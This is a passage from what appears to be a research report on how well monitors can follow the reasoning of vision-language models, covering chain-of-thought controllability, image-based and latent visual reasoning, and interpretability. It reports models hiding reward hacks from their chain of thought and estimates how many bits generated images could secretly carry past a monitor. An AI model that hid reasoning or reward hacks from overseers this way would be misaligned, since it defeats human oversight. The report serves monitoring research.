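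OpenAI says in the system card that it is "quite confident" that architectural changes do not explain the increase in controllability. This statement does not cover the other proxy for monitorability, no-CoT capability, which the card reports rose along with controllability. Looping might still raise controllability indirectly by increasing no-CoT capability, if a model that can solve a problem without writing out its reasoning is freer to write whatever an instruction demands. OpenAI does not publish the comparison behind its statement, so outsiders cannot check whether it rules out this indirect effect.

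Training is the best-supported explanation for the rise in controllability. OpenAI found that Astra's controllability increased especially during reinforcement learning, which it had not seen in previous models. METR's experiment shows that a small amount of training can change the score. OpenAI is fairly confident that no significant part of Astra's training graded the chain of thought directly. It was still investigating the cause of the increase when it released the model.

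Google has published evidence on what such grading can do. Its safety card for Gemini 4 Argon, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run, not part of any production model, that put pressure on the model's thoughts. During the run, the share of reward hacks that the model did not mention in its chain of thought rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the thoughts were no longer visible, the rate at which the model mentioned hacking stayed about the same.

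Google's result shows that pressure on the chain of thought can lead a model to misbehave without mentioning it there, but does not show that this happened to Astra. Cheng also notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro, an older Google model, controls its chain of thought better than any current model. Nobody noticed this when Google released it because the benchmark did not exist yet. Newer or more capable models therefore do not always control their chain of thought better, which suggests that developers' choices matter as well as general capability.

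Astra's monitorability probably declined both because pretraining, and perhaps looping, made written reasoning less necessary and because reinforcement learning gave it more control over what it writes. Training that raises controllability does not by itself explain why Astra can solve harder problems without writing out its reasoning.

### What would separate the explanations

The cleanest test would be to train two versions of a model, one with loops and one without, on the same data with the same amount of computation, and measure both proxies after pretraining and at intervals during reinforcement learning. If the looped version already had a much longer no-CoT horizon after pretraining, the architecture would be responsible. If both versions gained controllability at the same rate during reinforcement learning, looping would be an unlikely cause. OpenAI could run this test on models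 much smaller than Astra, although the result might change with scale.

An easier check is to plot no-CoT horizon against perplexity for several ordinary models and see whether a looped model lies on the same line. A point far above the line would mean that something other than better prediction had lengthened the horizon. If the point is on the line, looping could still have lengthened the horizon, because loops can also improve prediction and so lower perplexity. The developer therefore has to measure both how much looping lowers perplexity and how much it lengthens the horizon at a given perplexity.

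OpenAI could also run Astra with fewer loops and test it again. Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang did this with the small Ouro models, but the method works only if the model still functions properly at a loop count it wasn't trained with. Otherwise, a drop in no-CoT capability might mean only that the change had damaged the model.

To find out which part of training raised controllability, OpenAI could repeat a small reinforcement learning run, leaving out one part each time, such as model-generated examples or practice in following instructions. It would also help to know whether training rewarded short answers or short chains of thought, because most of Astra's monitorability gap came from chains that were short or empty. A reward for brevity could produce such chains without anyone grading their contents.

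To test for contamination, AISI could give Astra and Sol new competition problems written after both models finished training. If Astra's lead shrank sharply on these problems, much of the apparent jump would have come from memorization, leaving less for pretraining or looping to explain. The new problems would also have to be harder, because Astra already solves nearly everything on some existing benchmarks.

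## Reasoning with images that people can look at

Some models include pictures in their reasoning. They either edit an existing picture with tools and look at the result, or generate new pictures as intermediate steps. A monitor can view both kinds, which might help when the written reasoning is short. But a picture is useful evidence about the model's reasoning only if the model uses what the picture shows.

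### Cropping, zooming and drawing with tools

OpenAI's *Thinking with images* (2025) introduced tool-based image reasoning in the models o3 and o4-mini. In one example from OpenAI, a user uploads a photo of a notebook and asks what is written on it. The model works roughly as follows:

1. It loads the photo and notices that the text is upside down.
2. It calls a tool to rotate the photo.
3. The software runs the tool and adds the rotated picture to the model's sequence as new image tokens.
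4. The model looks at the result and crops it to the part with the writing.
5. It repeats such steps until it can read the text, then answers.

With these tools, OpenAI's models reached 95.7% on V*, a test of questions about small objects in large pictures. They also made unnecessary tool calls and sometimes misread what a crop showed. OpenAI has since withdrawn both models from ChatGPT, but the technique has spread. *VisualNeedle* (2026) tests GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with a crop tool, and researchers have used reinforcement learning to train open models such as DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner to crop and zoom. Other systems, such as Visual Sketchpad, call outside tools to draw sketches.

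This kind of reasoning is fairly easy to log. A crop request consists of coordinates, and anyone with the original picture can repeat it.

### Generating pictures as steps

A model that generates its own pictures can show things that are not in the original image, such as how a maze will look after the next move. In *Imagine while Reasoning in Space*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained Anole, a 7-billion-parameter model, to alternate between text and pictures. In their method, Multimodal Visualization-of-Thought, the model writes a step, draws the resulting state, and uses both to write the next step.

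The model received a picture and a list of moves and had to predict the outcome. One task used mazes, another involved carrying a printer to a table, and a third involved crossing a frozen lake with holes in the ice.

| Anole's reasoning | Maze | Printer | Frozen lake |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.7% | 72.5% | 77.9% |
| Text | 97.9% | 98.1% | 61.5% |
| Text and pictures | 93.0% | 95.1% | 85.6% |

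Text worked better when the layout was easy to describe. On the frozen lake, about 91% of the text model's mistakes came from writing down the holes' positions incorrectly. The pictures avoided this problem, and they contained information that another model could use. When Li and colleagues gave Anole's pictures to GPT-4o, its accuracy on the frozen lake rose from 46.6% with text reasoning to 80.2%.

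*Visual Planning* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) removed text entirely. Its model, trained only on images and video, had to find a route by drawing one state after another. After reinforcement learning, it found a shortest route in 80.6% of cases, averaged over three similar tasks, compared with 53.6% for a text model fine-tuned on the same data and 43.7% for Gemini 2.5 Pro without special training.

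Most of that advantage came from reinforcement learning. With supervised training alone, the image model scored 56.1%, only slightly more than the text model. Reinforcement learning did not help the text model on the frozen lake task, the only one for which Xu and colleagues report this comparison.

Unified models, which both interpret and generate images, can in principle do this on a wider range of problems. Examples include Google's Nano Banana 2 and the open models BAGEL and LongCat-Next. Their results are mixed. *ThinkMorph-SSL* (2026) reports that forcing a unified model to draw a picture before answering left its V* score unchanged at 61.3% and lowered its score on MMSI, another visual test, from 29.0% to 27.2%. In *Can image generation help visual reasoning?* (2026), two unified models did better on some tasks when they drew pictures, but the tasks differed between the models.

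Generating pictures also slows a model down. *Visual-OPSD* (2026) found that ThinkMorph, a model based on BAGEL, took 142.8 seconds per problem when it generated pictures and 10.0 seconds when it did not. Given this delay and the uneven gains, developers have little commercial reason to move general reasoning into pictures.

### Checking a maze one picture at a time

Mazes show how much a monitor can check under good conditions. For example, a dot might start at the top left of a three-by-three grid, with the goal at the bottom right and walls in the left and middle squares of the second row. The shortest route is then right, right, down, down.

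Suppose the model's first picture shows the dot in the middle of the top row, three moves from the goal. Xu and colleagues used a rule-based program to compare consecutive pictures, work out the move between them, and score it. They built it to provide rewards during training, but a monitor could run the same check. Here are three possible second pictures:

| Dot's new position | Move | Moves left | Verdict | Reward |
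|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top right | Right | 2 | Brings the dot closer | 1 |
| Top left | Left | 4 | Legal but unhelpful | 0 |
| Middle of the second row | Down, into a wall | – | Illegal | −5 |

At each step, a monitor could log and check:

- the image tokens as well as the decoded picture, since the model's next pass reads the tokens
- the move between the two pictures, and whether it is legal
- whether the walls and the goal are still in the same places
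- whether any accompanying text describes the same move
- whether the final list of moves matches the pictures, including their number.

The third check matters because generated pictures contain errors. In Li and colleagues' mazes, 93.4% of pictures showed the intended change correctly, but 10.1% had unwanted changes elsewhere. In the frozen lake pictures, background details varied from one to the next.

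A program can check a maze because the rules are known and every state has a definite appearance. Nobody can write such a program for a rough sketch of a building or a diagram of a computer network, so the monitor would have to be a person or a vision-language model, which accepts both pictures and text. *ViGoR-Bench* (2026) already uses a model to grade the intermediate frames of a maze solution, not just the last one. *Visual Reasoning Tracer* (2025) makes checking easier by requiring the model to mark the exact pixels that each written step refers to. Existing models largely could not do this, but a model trained for the task could. None of these checks is possible if a model never draws its visual steps.

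### Does the answer depend on the picture?

A model's answer may not depend on the pictures in its reasoning, even when they are correct. *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested this by swapping the crops in a model's reasoning for crops of the wrong part of the image. A separate test left the crops unchanged and inserted mistakes into the text. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on V* and on HR-Bench 4K, a test with very large images.

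| Model | V*, wrong crops | V*, wrong text | HR-Bench, wrong crops | HR-Bench, wrong text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | −1.05 | −13.09 | −0.75 | −13.25 |
| Pixel-Reasoner | −1.64 | −8.20 | −0.14 | −4.51 |

The wrong crops made almost no difference. Many of the original crops were also poor evidence. On V*, GPT-4o judged that they supported the model's answer in only 50% of cases for DeepEyes and 26% for Pixel-Reasoner. Liu and colleagues blame the training, which rewarded models for using crops regardless of their quality.

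However, the experiment kept the text fixed when it changed the crops. If a model had written "the umbrella is red" after processing a crop, that sentence remained after the swap, and the model could answer from it. The small effect therefore shows that the models relied little on the crops directly when they answered, but the crops may still have influenced the text.

*VisualNeedle* comes closer to testing the whole process. It replaces each crop as the tool returns it, so the model has to keep reasoning from the altered picture. Black, blurred or pixelated crops removed much of the tool's benefit for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Random crops gave accuracies of 23.7% and 25.7%, better than having no tool but worse than the crops the models had asked for. The test uses crowded scenes where the target is hard to see without zooming, so the models had more reason to rely on the crops. The models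 were also much stronger than the ones Liu and colleagues tested.

For monitoring, a crop is better evidence of what the model used when the model could not have seen the detail otherwise. *R^2* (2026) tells judges to ask whether a careful reader could already have seen the relevant detail in the original image, and not to call a crop necessary just because the answer is correct or the crop shows the right place. *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026) has people and a Gemini model judge whether crops helped, and keeps only the labels they agree on. According to *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection* (2026), several studies have found that most of the gains from training models to use visual tools come from better general ability rather than from the returned images.

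Training can make the crops more useful. Liu and colleagues added a reward for crops from which a judge could answer the question without seeing anything else:

reward = accuracy + format + α × s × m

Here s is 1 if the judge answers correctly and 0 otherwise, and α sets the weight of the term. The factor m is the average number of image tokens in a group of attempts divided by the number in this attempt, so it gives smaller crops a larger reward. Without m, the model learned to submit very large crops, sometimes the whole picture. With m, the share of V* crops that supported the answer rose to 61%. Wrong crops now lowered the V* score by 3.66 points, but wrong text lowered it by 17.80, so the answers still depended far more on the text.

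*How and What to Imagine?* (2026) also tests whether a model uses a picture it has generated, by blocking its access to that picture when it answers. After standard training, blocking the picture made little difference because the model relied mainly on the original images. A modified training method hid part of the evidence in the original images while the model answered, so it had to get that evidence from its own picture. After this training, blocking the picture lowered accuracy, particularly on questions that required visual reasoning.

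Zhu, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Visual Generation Help Visual Understanding in Unified Multimodal Models?*, gave models helper pictures of varying quality. A good helper was a copy of the puzzle with a grid and coordinates added. For two Qwen models on easy mazes, the results were:

| Helper picture | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.6-Plus |
|---|---|---|
| None, text reasoning only | 25.0% | 70.0% |
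| Random noise | 8.3% | 60.0% |
| Picture from a different maze | 5.0% | 15.0% |
| Drawn by Nano Banana 2 | 45.0% | 83.3% |
| Correct | 90.0% | 100.0% |

Both models used the helper. The stronger model lost 10 points with noise and 55 with a plausible picture of the wrong maze, presumably because it could tell that the noise was useless. The Qwen models had not drawn these pictures, so the test shows that models can rely on a picture, but it doesn't show that a model's own drawings reveal how it reasons.

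Some apparent benefits of drawing came from a hint in the instructions. Earlier tests, and the first version of Zhu and colleagues' test, told models to draw exactly as many pictures as the shortest solution had moves, which gave away part of the answer. When Zhu and colleagues withheld the number, the open model Show-o2's score on a parking puzzle fell from 56.6% to 0%. Drawing a single helper picture raised Nano Banana 2's maze score from 35% to 55%, but drawing every move lowered it to 10%, even when the model was told the number of moves.

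### Visual cues that the text leaves out

A monitor that sees the same picture as the model may still not know which part of it affected the answer. In *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025) tested whether models mention such influences. They asked the models which of two objects in a photo was closer to the camera, with a coloured box around each object. They then added cues that pointed to the right or wrong answer, either in the text (such as a hint or an asterisk beside an option) or in the picture (such as a written hint, a thicker box or a change in which object was on the left).

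The analysis compared pairs of questions in which the cue had changed the model's answer, and GPT-4.1 judged whether the model acknowledged the cue in its written reasoning. Models trained with reinforcement learning acknowledged cues far more often than other models, which almost never did. Even the reinforcement-learning models mentioned visual cues less often than textual ones, and they hardly ever mentioned the thickness of a box or the left-right position.

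The same problem occurred with ordinary photos. When models classified birds as land or water birds, all of them reported at significant rates that they had used the background. When they judged whether a celebrity was blond, none reported using the person's gender, although many mentioned it. Balasubramanian and colleagues suggest that models report using a cue when relying on it seems reasonable.

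They also found that the models sometimes reasoned correctly toward one answer and then abruptly gave the other. These reversals are a possible warning sign that a monitor could flag without knowing their cause, but they were less common with visual cues. The models date from 2024 and 2025. For OpenAI's o4-mini, the researchers saw only a summary of the reasoning, which may have left out some acknowledgements.

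### How well vision-language monitors do

Sánchez Villegas, Lewis-Lim and colleagues (2026) tested both the model and the monitor in *Reasoning Dynamics and the Limits of Monitoring Modality Reliance in Vision-Language Models*. They added a misleading text hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor had said the answer was B, to mathematics problems that appeared entirely inside an image. One monitor, Qwen3-VL-32B, read the resulting chain of thought and judged either whether a hint had influenced the model or, without being told about hints, whether the model had relied mainly on text or on the image.

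For models trained to reason at length, the monitor did better when it was told to look for a hint. Otherwise, it often mistook reasoning based on the hint for a genuine reading of the diagram, because the long explanations were fluent and coherent. Models without such training mentioned the hint less often, but their short explanations more obviously contradicted the picture. A newer monitor, GPT-5.4-mini, scored about the same as Qwen on a smaller set of cases, so the difficulty is probably not specific to one weak monitor.

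In deployment, a monitor usually doesn't know what misleading cue to look for. Sánchez Villegas and colleagues also found that most hints had a similar effect whether they appeared in the text or the image. But a subtle hint, disguised as a line of debugging output, had a reliable effect only when it was in the image. This suggests a monitor should inspect input images as well as text, especially if an attacker could have altered the images.

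These monitors read written reasoning about pictures. The judges used for image crops and maze frames look at the intermediate pictures, but they grade them for relevance or correctness. The experiments do not show how well a vision-language monitor would detect sabotage or deception in a series of generated pictures.

### How much information a picture could hide

A generated picture can also carry information that nobody sees. Suppose a model draws with 1,024 image tokens, each chosen from a codebook of 8,192 entries. Choosing one entry conveys log₂ 8,192 = 13 bits, so the picture can carry at most

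1,024 × 13 = 13,312 bits

That is as much information as about 800 word tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000. In the maze, a viewer who already knows the previous state learns only which of four moves the model chose, which is 2 bits.

Most of the 13,312 bits are not available for hidden messages, because most combinations of tokens would not produce a recognisable maze. But if every token had one substitute that looked the same to a person, the choice between them could hide one bit per token, or 1,024 bits in the whole picture. With four interchangeable versions of each token, the picture could hide 2,048 bits. The next forward pass receives the tokens themselves, so it could distinguish versions that a person cannot. Models that generate continuous image vectors have no codebook to limit the number of choices, and their capacity depends on how precisely they can write and read the numbers.

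Cropping lets a model add much less information. If each of a crop's four coordinates can take 1,000 values, the request carries about 40 bits, all visible in the log. The rest of the crop comes from the original picture.

There appear to be no reports of a model using the spare capacity of its generated pictures to reason in secret. The backgrounds in Li and colleagues' pictures shift without changing the depicted state, but drawing errors are enough to explain this. Even in text, where researchers have looked harder, *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* (2026) reports that nobody has observed a production model hiding its reasoning inside innocent-looking output. In its experiments, models learned to hide a message more easily than to reason in hidden form.

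The training method could change this. Xu and colleagues rewarded each picture for showing a legal, useful move, so the model got no direct benefit from hidden content. Rewarding only the final answer would reinforce any choice of image tokens that helped the model get it right, including choices people couldn't see in the picture.

One test would be to replace each generated picture with a clean drawing of the same state. If accuracy fell, the original tokens might have carried information that people missed, or the model might be unused to the new drawing style. Zhu and colleagues made a similar replacement with correct helper pictures, but most of the open unified models scored near zero with either version, so their results cannot settle the question.

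## Reasoning with visual tokens that are never drawn

Drawing a picture at each step is slow, and a model may need only some of the information in it. Several teams have therefore trained vision-language models to produce latent visual tokens, vectors that replace the picture in the reasoning and are never decoded into an image. As in Coconut, the model feeds its last hidden state back in as the next input. A monitor given the transcript can read only the markers that open and close the latent block.

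### Learning from a helper image

Ordinary training doesn't teach a model to put visual information in these vectors, so developers have to give it something to match. Yang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Mental Imagery*, use a helper image. For a maze, this is the map with the correct route drawn in red arrows. They train their model, Mirage, as follows:

1. Software makes a helper image for each training problem, and a larger model writes step-by-step reasoning that refers to it.
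2. The model being trained, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, turns the helper image into patch vectors, which the software averages down to four target vectors.
3. In the first stage, the model learns to write the reasoning and, where the helper image belongs, to produce four hidden states that match the targets.
4. In the second stage, the targets disappear. The model produces its own vectors, and training scores only the text. Errors in the text that follows the vectors flow back into them, so training changes the vectors to whatever helps the model write that text.
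5. Reinforcement learning then rewards correct answers and the right format.

The matching loss in the first stage uses cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. In its standard form, for a hidden state h and a target e, it is

visual loss = 1 − cos(h, e)

The trained model works without a helper image. It writes the opening marker, produces its latent tokens and goes back to writing text.

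The second stage improves performance but may make the vectors harder to read. On a maze-planning test, Mirage scored 58% with both stages, 52% without the first and 21% without the second. After the second stage, the vectors no longer have to resemble a picture, so even a perfect decoder might not turn them into a map with arrows. When Yang and colleagues plotted the vectors in two dimensions, they lay close to the cluster of real image features but outside it.

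### Learning from a region or a teacher

Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Visual Reasoning*, do without helper images. Their model, LVR, learns from questions that come with a box around the relevant part of the picture. The targets v are the image tokens inside that box, and the loss is the average squared distance between them and the model's hidden states h:

L = (1/T) Σₜ |hₜ − vₜ|²

If a question is about an umbrella that covers 12 image tokens, the model learns to reproduce those 12 vectors in order. During training, it receives the correct previous vector at each step, but in use it has only the vectors it has generated, so errors can build up. The team applied reinforcement learning only to a smaller 3-billion-parameter version. This stage drops the region targets and rewards correct answers and the use of latent mode. The model never learned to stop reliably. When it was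 left to end latent mode itself, its score on V*, the test with small objects in large pictures, fell from 81.7% to 39.8%. Developers therefore fix the number of latent steps in advance.

*Monet* (Wang, Shi et al., 2025) uses a less direct target, similar to CODI's. A teacher model sees the helper images and describes them. A student model produces latent tokens that can attend to the helper images, but its later text tokens cannot. Training moves the student's activations at the descriptive words towards the teacher's, and sends the corrections back only through the latent tokens, so the visual information has to pass through them. In the next stage, another copy of the model learns to produce the same latent tokens without seeing the helper images.

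Reinforcement learning normally raises or lowers the probability of words, but a vector has no such probability. Monet's method treats each vector from an earlier attempt as a random draw centred on the vector the updated model would produce at that point. It then calculates

ratio = exp(−|h_old − h_new|² / 2σ²)

where σ sets how quickly the ratio falls with distance. If the attempt gave the right answer, training increases the ratio and so pulls the model's vector towards the successful one. The reward depends only on the answer and its format, so at this stage nothing keeps the vectors visual.

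### Reported gains

Before reinforcement learning, all three models beat their base model, but so did some models trained on the same data without latent tokens. MMVP tests whether a model notices subtle differences between images.

| Model and test | Base model | Same data, no latent tokens | With latent tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirage, maze planning, answer only | 6% | 72% | 76% |
| Mirage, maze planning, written reasoning | 6% | 47% | 58% |
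| LVR, V* | 78.5% | 79.1% | 81.7% |
| LVR, MMVP | 66.7% | 65.7% | 71.7% |
| Monet, V* | 76.4% | 81.7% | 82.2% |
| Monet, HR-Bench 8K | 63.8% | 61.6% | 66.0% |

Most of Mirage's gain on mazes, and nearly all of Monet's on V*, came from the training data. V* has only 191 questions, so LVR's 2.6-point lead over ordinary training amounts to five questions. After reinforcement learning, Monet reached 83.3% on V* and 68.0% on HR-Bench 8K, but Wang and colleagues chose the best of four latent lengths at test time, which tends to inflate the scores.

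### Replacing the tokens

In *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?*, Viveiros, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026) tested whether such models use their latent tokens. They examined LVR, Monet, ILVR and their own earlier model, LanteRn. LanteRn resembles LVR but encodes the relevant crop as a separate image. ILVR produces several latent blocks and takes its targets from a slowly updated copy of itself.

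The researchers replaced each model's latent tokens with random noise, zeros, or tokens from a crop of an unrelated image. They also tried closing the latent block as soon as it opened. The table shows accuracy on V*, using the versions of LanteRn and Monet trained with reinforcement learning.

| Model | Own tokens | Unrelated crop | Noise | Zeros | No tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ILVR | 63% | 61% | 60% | 65% | 46% |
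| LVR | 80% | 81% | 81% | 80% | 81% |
| LanteRn | 72% | 71% | 70% | 70% | 71% |
| Monet | 82% | 79% | 80% | 80% | 78% |

On BLINK, a set of visual perception tasks, LVR improved from 68% to 76% when zeros replaced its tokens.

Some replacements sharply reduced accuracy. ILVR lost 17 points on V* without its tokens. On VisCoT, a set of questions with marked image regions, replacing the tokens with zeros cut the score of the version of Monet trained without reinforcement learning from 76% to 41%. But models can fail on such input simply because it is unlike anything in their training. Tokens from an unrelated crop are a fairer test because they resemble normal input but contain nothing useful for the question. With these, the same version of Monet scored 75%.

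Viveiros and colleagues count a model as relying on its tokens only if it does significantly better with them than with every replacement. None of the six model versions met this standard on any of the three benchmarks. The small size of V* and BLINK can't fully explain this, since the statistical test on VisCoT used 3,000 questions.

This seems to conflict with an earlier finding by Monet's developers that, on tasks like those in its training data, the model did worst when it produced no latent tokens. The V* results partly agree with that finding, since Monet lost four points without latent tokens. But it lost only two when noise or zeros replaced them, so part of the benefit may come from the extra computing steps or the familiar format rather than the tokens' contents.

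### Why the models bypass their tokens

To test whether the models produce bad tokens but would use good ones, Viveiros and colleagues gave them tokens computed from the correct helper image for each VisCoT question.

| Model | Own tokens | Tokens from the correct image | Best uninformative replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| ILVR | 62% | 63% | 64% |
| LVR | 73% | 77% | 78% |
| LanteRn | 83% | 83% | 82% |
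| Monet | 83% | 86% | 85% |

The correct tokens helped hardly more than meaningless ones. Viveiros and colleagues attribute this to the training data. The helper images in VisCoT are crops of the input picture, so the original image tokens already contain the same information and the latent tokens add little. In support of this, a version of LanteRn trained with fixed filler tokens scored 79%, the same as a version with correct latent tokens.

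They then trained LanteRn on pictures with the relevant region blacked out, so that only the latent tokens contained the missing detail. The tokens' contents now affected accuracy, which was 75% with correct tokens and 59–61% with replacements.

A second experiment left the input picture intact. The model saw a Tetris-like shape before and after a rotation and had to pick the same rotation of another shape from four options. The helper image showed the rotated shape. LanteRn scored 86% with tokens from that image and 25%, no better than guessing, when they were replaced with zeros. With its own tokens it reached only 33%, about the same as a model trained with filler tokens, so it had learned to use the helper image but not to generate useful tokens of its own.

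The models also tend to produce nearly identical tokens for different questions. On VisCoT, the average cosine similarity between a model's tokens across questions ranged from 0.82 to 0.98. For the correct tokens it was 0.22 to 0.60, except in Monet, where it was 0.96. Viveiros and colleagues also ranked the correct tokens for 300 questions by their similarity to each set of tokens a model produced. The correct tokens for the same question were in the top ten at most 10% of the time, compared with 3.3% by chance.

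### From the picture to the tokens to the answer

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion a few months earlier in *Imagination Helps Visual Reasoning, But Not Yet in Latent Space*. They treat latent reasoning as a causal chain in which the input affects the latent tokens, which in turn affect the answer. If either link is broken, the tokens are not passing useful information from the picture to the answer.

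One test of whether latent tokens depend on the input compared those of Monet, LVR and Mirage across different questions. The tokens were very similar even when the tasks had little in common, and they became more similar with each latent step. LVR's tokens were nearly identical by the second step and Monet's by the fifth.

To test whether latent tokens affect the answer, researchers replaced every latent token in Monet with a single vector, the same one for all questions. Accuracy rose from 82.7% to 83.3% on V* and fell from 71.1% to 70.1% on HR-Bench 4K. Mirage scored 77.0% on a maze test with its own tokens and 76.2% with noise in their place. Replacing them with vectors close to zero cut its score to 35.5%, but this was because the change made the model repeat itself.

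Li and colleagues also tested what Monet's tokens contain. They collected the tokens that Monet produced for V* questions and wrote 30 new multiple-choice questions about the same image regions. If the original question was about an object's colour, for example, a new one might be about its shape. Given only the latent tokens and the new question, Monet did worse than models that guessed from the question text alone. It scored 76.7% when given the original image, so the questions were answerable.

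This test is small and hard to pass. A vector that kept only the colour would fail a question about shape, even if the colour had determined the original answer. Monet was also never trained to answer from latent tokens without a picture. The poor score is good evidence that the tokens are not a compressed copy of the region, but weaker evidence that they contain nothing relevant. The replacement tests are more convincing on that point.

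### Describing the picture in words

Li and colleagues also built a text-based alternative, CapImagine. They had another model describe what each helper image in Monet's training data showed, such as the details in an enlarged region or a number marked on a chart. They removed faulty and ambiguous examples, then trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the remaining 17,000 to write such descriptions as part of its reasoning.

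| Training | V* | HR-Bench 8K | MME-RealWorld-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monet, full data | 83.3% | 68.0% | 46.9% |
| Monet, same 17,000 examples | 79.6% | 67.9% | – |
| CapImagine, descriptions removed | 82.7% | 69.8% | 53.5% |
| CapImagine | 85.9% | 70.7% | 54.8% |

Monet's developers had reported 55.5% on MME-RealWorld-Lite, a test with real-world images, but Li and colleagues could not reproduce that score. Much of CapImagine's advantage on this test comes from the cleaner data, since the version without descriptions does nearly as well. The descriptions add between 0.9 and 3.2 points on these tests. CapImagine was about as fast as Monet on V*, even though it writes everything out.

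CapImagine's answers also depended on the text. When another model rewrote the descriptions to support a wrong answer, accuracy on V* fell from 85.9% to 22.5%. This result isn't directly comparable with Monet's, because the altered text supported a wrong answer, while the replacement vectors used with Monet didn't favor any answer. Still, it shows that the descriptions a monitor would read can change CapImagine's answers.

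### What this means for a monitor

If latent visual tokens have little effect on answers, a monitor loses little by not seeing them. Translating them into words could miss what produced the answer, as with Coconut's vectors on graph search, and here it could also mislead. If a tool decoded LVR's tokens as "red umbrella, left side", a monitor might think the answer was based on the umbrella when it came from another part of the picture. Before anyone relies on such a translation, it makes sense to replace the tokens and check whether the model's behaviour changes.

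For the models in these tests, a developer also has little reason to accept hidden visual steps, since written descriptions worked at least as well. But the tests measure average accuracy on harmless questions. If the visual tokens affected one answer in a thousand, the average would barely change, and a monitor looks for rare cases. A model could also get the same number of answers right after the tokens are replaced, but on different questions.

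The remedies for unused tokens would make hidden steps more important. Viveiros and colleagues recommend training data in which the helper image contains something the model can't easily get from the input. A model that learned to produce accurate tokens for these images would do visual work that doesn't appear in the text.

### Later models whose tokens affect answers

Xiao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Latent Visual Reasoning*, edited pictures, for example by altering the colour of a mug. The edits changed the correct answer in 81–86% of cases, but LVR gave a different answer in only 6–13%, and its latent tokens hardly changed.

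Their own model, ReaLVR, gets feedback on the tokens it produces itself. Training makes each token more similar to the relevant image region than to regions from other pictures:

margin = sim(token, relevant region) − sim(token, closest wrong region)

The training applies more pressure to tokens that receive more attention when the model reads the correct answer than when it reads its own wrong ones. As a result, ReaLVR's tokens changed far more than LVR's when the picture changed. When Xiao and colleagues replaced the eight tokens that the answer attended to most, the probability of the correct answer fell from 0.70 to 0.59 in ReaLVR and by four percentage points in LVR. They also trained a version with 235 billion parameters, which beat its base model by one to two points on three tests, so the method isn't limited to small models.

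ReaLVR's tokens are hard to read as words. Xiao and colleagues applied the model's output layer to 376 of them, as the logit lens does, and every one came out as "<", the first character of the marker that closes the latent block. Yet a linear probe on the same kind of vectors was 99.9% accurate at identifying which BLINK task the model was doing. A monitor that relied on the word readout would wrongly conclude that the tokens carried no information. The probe result is modest, though, because the question alone may reveal the task.

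Li, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *VideoLVR*, apply the idea to video. Their model learns to pick out the right visual token from all the tokens in the video, so it must distinguish nearly identical frames. It averaged 63.95% on five video tests, compared with 61.31% for its base model. Replacing its latent tokens with zeros lowered the average to 62.75%, and replacing them with noise lowered it to 62.07%, with accuracy falling on all five tests in both cases. The effect is small, and some of it may come from zeros and noise being unfamiliar input. The researchers did not rule this out by trying tokens from an unrelated video.

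VideoLVR's reinforcement learning stage could make the model's latent steps easier to log. At each step, the model chooses one of the video's tokens as its next input. Each choice therefore corresponds to a known moment and position in the video, which a developer could record and show to a monitor. Without this stage, the model uses a predicted vector as its next input, and that vector need not match any token in the video.

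## Reading what image tokens mean inside a model

If visual tokens affect a model's answers, as ReaLVR's do, a monitor needs to know what they contain. Most methods for finding out come from research on ordinary vision-language models, which receive a picture from the user and write about it. Researchers can check their interpretations of these models' tokens against the picture, but they have no such picture for latent visual tokens.

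### Why image tokens are harder to read than words

The word "tower" always enters a model as the same vector, and anyone with the model's weights can trace that vector back to the word. But image tokens can differ for every patch of every picture, and no lookup table links them to words.

A token may also describe more than its own patch, because the encoder passes information between patches. *Reading Images Like Texts* (2025) explains that this makes the meaning of a single token more complex in the encoder's deeper layers. Other tokens have hardly any meaning. *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026) describes a small set of image tokens that are almost the same in every picture and act as attention sinks, positions that attract attention without adding information.

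Inside the language model, a method that works at one layer can fail at another. *LatentLens* (Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) compared tokens at each layer with their starting vectors. When developers had trained only the projection and left the language model unchanged, the cosine similarity for word tokens often fell below 0.4 by layer 4, while for image tokens it often stayed above 0.8 into the middle layers. In Qwen2-VL-7B, whose developers had also trained the language model, the similarity for image tokens fell from 0.96 to 0.10.

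### Removing tokens and decoding them into words

In an early study, *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024) located the information about an object in a picture before trying to read it. They replaced some of the 576 image tokens in LLaVA 1.5, an open model, with an average image token. They used only pictures in which the model could identify the object but failed when noise covered it, so it couldn't guess the object from the rest of the scene. The table shows how many of the model's correct identifications became wrong after the replacement.

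| Tokens replaced | Describing the picture | Yes-or-no questions | Open questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The object's own (13 on average) | 33% | 15% | 33% |
| The object's own and adjacent ones (33) | 72% | 51% | 87% |
| 40 that an attribution method ranked highest | 49% | 36% | 50% |
| 40 at random | 2% | 0% | 0% |

Most of the information was at the object's location, but some was in the neighbouring patches. *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2026) repeated this kind of test on three models and also found that they relied on the object's tokens, more for locating the object than for naming it.

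Neo and colleagues read the tokens with the logit lens. The results could be quite specific, as when patches on a sweater gave "swe", "diam" and "cross", apparently for the sweater and its diamond and cross patterns. But even at the best layer for each picture, only 23.7% of the patches on an object decoded to the object's name. For Qwen2-VL-2B the figure was 6.5%. This measure is strict, since it counts "diam" as a failure, but choosing the best layer afterwards raises the percentages.

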